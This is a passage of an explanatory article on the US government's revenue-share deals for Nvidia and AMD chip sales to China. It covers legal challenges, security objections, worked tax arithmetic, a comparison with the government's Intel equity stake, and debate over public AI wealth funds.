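The charge lowers Nvidia's net income and therefore the tax it owes California. If the charge cost Nvidia $600 million and California counted a tenth of the company's sales, the state would lose about $5.3 million at its 8.84% tax rate. That would be a specific loss of tax revenue, which the Supreme Court has accepted as an injury. The government would answer that without the deal there would be no licensed sales to tax. California loses money only compared with a situation in which Nvidia gets its licenses for free.

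### Shareholder suits and bills in Congress

The only known lawsuit about the payments was filed in January 2026, when two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court. They claimed that ECRA prohibits the government from requiring payments in connection with a license. They did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. They asked for access to company records, which investors often use to decide whether to sue directors for breaching their duties to the company. The case has produced no widely reported ruling, and even a complete victory would have left the tariff in place.

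Later investor suits concern Huang. One, filed in California, accuses Nvidia's leaders of insider trading, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. Another, filed on December 4, challenges Huang's reinstatement, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service expects that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response will decide in practice whether the president has this power. In November, senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would generally forbid licenses to export certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one through a joint resolution, which normally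 needs the president's signature. The bill was still a proposal in late March 2026, and there is no sign that it has taken effect since.

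## What happens when a government earns money from sales it regulates?

The main objection to the payments is that paying for a license doesn't make a chip any less dangerous to national security, and that a company shouldn't have to pay to sell a chip that is safe. This objection would apply even if the payments were legal.

### The security objection

When the 15% arrangement became public, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, called it "a dangerous misuse of export controls", according to Export Compliance Daily. He said the government should prohibit dangerous sales, not make money from them, and feared that China and America's allies would conclude that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, warned against a precedent that gives the government a reason to license technology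 that improves China's AI.

The United States needs its allies' cooperation because it doesn't control the whole chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment that chip factories need, and Washington has pressed both to restrict sales to China at a cost to their own companies. That request is harder to make while Washington charges American companies for exceptions to its own restrictions.

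Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, was more concerned about the credibility of the controls. She said the deal suggested that "political whim and personalist politics" determined what companies could sell, rather than careful calculation about Chinese military power. She called this "ruinous for a functioning export control regime", as Gordon reported in *U.S.-China chip war* (2025). A company that thinks a new restriction is negotiable has good reason to ask for a meeting with the president before it changes its plans.

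Former officials worried about how the deal would affect other exporters. Thea Kendler, who once oversaw export licensing, described "a sort of quid pro quo that doesn't belong in national security" and thought the process might not treat all companies equally. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, wrote that licenses appeared to be "now up for sale". Others asked anonymously whether companies could strike similar deals to supply buyers on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.

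The objection oversimplifies a little, because risk is a matter of degree. A chip might help China's military slightly and American companies a great deal. A government could reasonably allow the sale and charge for the remaining risk, much as some governments tax pollution without banning it. But the charge should rise with the risk, or the revenue should fund measures that reduce it.

The rate rose with the power of the chip, from 15% for the H20 to 25% for the H200. But Trump reached both figures by haggling, and officials have not publicly tied either one to an estimate of harm. *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a 'model'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the money would go toward the national debt. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Chip Sales to China Set Troubling Precedent* (2025) criticized the White House for neither linking permission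 to security safeguards nor promising to reinvest the money in AI. The January 2026 rule for the H200 added safeguards, but they reduce the risk whether or not anyone pays a tariff.

### Which replies justify the payment?

Trump defended the H20 sales by calling the chip "obsolete". Bessent agreed, telling Bloomberg TV that there were "no national security concerns here" and that the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025). How far China had caught up was uncertain. Earlier in August, Gordon had rated the H20 ahead of Chinese chips, but wrote on August 14 that Huawei's processors compared favorably with the Nvidia chips sold in China.

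Sales of the H200 are harder to defend this way. Rep. Amo's office pointed out that Trump approved them only hours after the Justice Department had described keeping such chips from China as a national security imperative.

A second defense is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rework some of it if they switch to Huawei's, so early sales can lead to later ones. When the Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20, Bessent took this as a sign that Beijing feared Nvidia would become the standard in China.

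William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, said that sales help American companies pay for developing their next products. But he doubted that either selling chips or withholding them would change China's plan to build its own. Beijing's later limits on H200 imports support his doubt, because a strategy of making Chinese developers dependent on American chips can't work if their government restricts how many they buy.

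Both defenses are arguments for allowing the sales, and neither explains why the companies should pay. The second is even a reason against the payment, since a government that wanted Chinese developers to depend on Nvidia would want the chips to be cheap. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, argued that the charge would raise the price of American chips in China and make them less competitive.

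Only Bessent's third argument, that "the U.S. taxpayer gets a share", supports the payment itself. But taxpayers already receive a share of Nvidia's profits through the corporate income tax, so a defender has to explain why these sales should be charged extra. The best answer is probably that the license is valuable because the government restricts everyone else. Governments also charge companies to drill on public land or use radio frequencies, but there they are selling access to a public resource. When the government reviews an export license, it is supposed to judge whether the sale is safe.

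The payment also came after the decision to allow the sales. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the 15% was an add-on and an "opportunity to raise government revenue".

### Does the money distort the regulator's judgment?

Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, warned that the arrangement "creates perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to issue licenses that undermine security. Under a revenue share, the government receives money only when it approves a sale. If it later learns that a chip is more dangerous than it thought, it will lose income by tightening the rules. The Tax Policy Center also saw a risk that the government might favor the companies that pay it over their competitors, and that companies might use political influence to win exemptions.

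The budgetary incentive looks weak. The Tax Policy Center cited a Wall Street estimate that the 15% arrangement would raise about $2 billion, less than 0.05% of the $4.1 trillion gap that the center says the 2025 budget law opened in federal finances. If the money went toward the national debt, BIS would not keep it, so a licensing officer would gain nothing by approving doubtful applications. Pressure to approve them is more likely to come from the president, who negotiated the deal himself and wants to show results.

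In August 2025 Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Gordon that the backlash would probably discourage any further weakening of the controls. Less than four months later, Trump agreed to sales of a much stronger chip, with the government taking a larger share of the revenue. His decision is consistent with Harrell's warning but doesn't prove it, because he also had other reasons to agree, including a trade truce with Beijing and Nvidia's lobbying.

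The licensing records suggest that officials did not simply maximize revenue. By May 2026 they had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had requested. At a customs value of $20,000 per chip, the tariff would be about $4.4 billion on the approved chips, compared with $17 billion on all the chips requested. Officials did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some requests may still have been waiting for a decision.

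If an American data center and a Chinese company want the same H200, the government earns the tariff only if it lets the Chinese company buy it. This gives the government a financial reason to allow the sales that the controls are meant to limit.

### What a share of revenue takes from a sale

Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make and deliver. A 15% revenue share takes $15, which is 30% of the $50 gross profit. A 25% share takes $25, or half. (The tariff on the H200 would take that much only if the customs value equaled the sale price.)

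The seller can try to pass the charge on to the buyer by raising the price. To keep its full $50, it must charge $100 ÷ (1 − rate), which is $117.65 at 15% and $133.33 at 25%.

| Charge | Price | Government receives | Seller keeps | Extra cost to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| 15% | $100 | $15 | $35 | $0 |
| 15% | $110 | $16.50 | $43.50 | $10 |
| 15% | $117.65 | $17.65 | $50 | $17.65 |
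| 25% | $100 | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| 25% | $133.33 | $33.33 | $50 | $33.33 |

The table assumes that the customer still buys at the higher price. Who bears the charge depends mostly on what else the customer can buy. A Chinese company that can use Huawei's chips instead will resist an increase, so Nvidia would have to absorb most of the charge or lose the sale. During a shortage like the one in October 2026, buyers might pay nearly all of it. Chinese companies would then be paying the US Treasury, which is the best outcome for the policy's defenders. But a higher price also encourages smuggling and gives China another reason to develop its own chips, as the Tax Policy Center noted.

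A profits tax takes a share of profit instead of revenue. The US federal rate is 21%, close to the 20.2% average that Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* gives for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With no other charge, a 21% tax takes $10.50 of the $50 profit on the $100 sale. If the seller also pays a 15% revenue share and can deduct it, its taxable profit falls to $35 and its tax to $7.35. The government then collects $22.35 in total. The $15 revenue share adds only $11.85 to what the government collects because it reduces the income tax by $3.15.

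The difference is greatest when margins are thin. If costs rise to $95, the profits tax falls to $1.05, but the revenue share still takes $15 and turns a $5 profit into a $10 loss. The company would then be better off not selling.

### Four ways for a state to take a share

The revenue share is one of several ways a government can take a financial share in an AI company. It can also buy an equity stake, hold a golden share (a special share with a veto over named company decisions) or tax profits. According to TensorFeed, the administration also took a golden share in US Steel as a condition of the company's deal with Japan's Nippon Steel.

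| | 15% revenue share | Equity stake (Intel) | Golden share | Profits tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state receives | 15% of licensed China sales | Any rise in share value, plus any dividends | A veto, usually no income | A percentage of profit |
| Does it bear losses? | No | Yes, if the shares fall | Usually not | Partly, because tax falls with profit |
| Does it gain a vote? | No | Yes, but it must usually follow the board | A veto on named decisions | No |
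| Who authorizes it? | The president, who has named no law | The Commerce Department, using funds Congress provided | Depends on the law or agreement that creates it | Congress |
| How does it end? | Officials stop asking, or sales stop | The government sells its shares | The government gives it up, or its terms expire | Congress changes the law |

The US government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel less than two weeks after Trump confirmed the 15% arrangement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes an agreement of August 22, 2025, under which the Commerce Department would receive up to 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion was unpaid grant money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department. A third party would hold the shares tied to the Secure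 Enclave money until the government paid for them.

The shares amount to 9.9% of Intel at an average price of $20.47, below the market price at the time. Intel's announcement of the deal described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The department must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, but it can vote freely on any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. It also received warrants, which let it buy roughly another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies.

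The department could not sell this investment for the first year, and after that it can sell only through broad offerings to many investors. These limits make it harder for the government to exit the investment than to stop asking Nvidia for 15%.

An owner's return also varies much more. The government's Intel stake was worth about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, and $24 billion on November 6, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). Even then, the government had a paper gain of about $15.5 billion. To collect as much from a 15% revenue share, it would need more than $100 billion in chip sales. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government has to sell shares to turn the gain into cash.

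The government risks less than an ordinary investor would, because it paid for its Intel shares with money it had already awarded to the company as grants. If the shares became worthless, the government would lose money it would otherwise have given away. Intel gave up shares but received the funds sooner, and the government released it from many of the obligations attached to the grants.

How freely Intel agreed is disputed. A Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). The lawyer also told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A shareholder is suing the board and the department, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel says the board negotiated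 and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

A government also has a conflict of interest when it owns shares in a company it regulates. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, told The Financial Express that deals like Intel's shift the government's attention from protecting the public interest to "ensuring that its investment pays off". Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that the managers of a public fund with Nvidia shares would support chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as private investors do.

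Under the 15% arrangement, the government earns money only from sales to China and has no stake in what happens to Nvidia afterward. A shareholder would also profit from Nvidia's domestic sales, and might oppose a China sale that would damage the company in the long run.

### Did the "beta test" spread?

Bessent expected the arrangement to spread to other industries. "Now that we have the model and the beta test ..." he asked on August 13, 2025. The clearest successor, the 25% arrangement, is in the same industry. There is no clear sign that exporters in other industries have received licenses in return for a share of their revenue.

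The administration did expand its role as an investor. Fortune (2026) counted 30 investment deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, in areas including defense, energy, semiconductors and critical minerals. The deals show that the administration wants a financial share in companies, but they are much more like the Intel deal than the Nvidia deal.

The arrangement also comes up in the debate over giving the public a share of frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. Scott Stanford cited the government's cut of Nvidia's China revenue in a 2026 op-ed for The Information, *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*. He used it to illustrate his objection that the money or shares would go to the government, and that nobody had explained how an individual citizen would receive anything.

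John deVadoss, a former Microsoft manager, was more enthusiastic in an earlier proposal, *Congress should establish a public AI wealth fund* (2025), written within weeks of the deal. He called the deal "precisely the platform" for a fund that would pay Americans an annual dividend. He took from the deal the idea that the public should share in AI's profits, but he did not propose to finance the fund with export charges. He wanted warrants from subsidized companies, a tax on large-scale computing, a surtax on exceptional AI profits and fees on some data centers.

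The arrangement would be hard to apply to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. It covered two chipmakers' sales to one country and gave the government no say in how anyone develops AI. The government had bargaining power because it could lift an export ban. An AI company that sells a chatbot to American customers doesn't need an export license, so the president cannot offer it the same deal.

A president could still negotiate a revenue share with such a company by other means. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who favor public ownership established by law, warn that if a stake is based only on a contract, any administration could undo it without public debate. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they also point out that the executive branch has already forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. If the government had been collecting a share of Fable's revenue,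 that order would have reduced the government's income.
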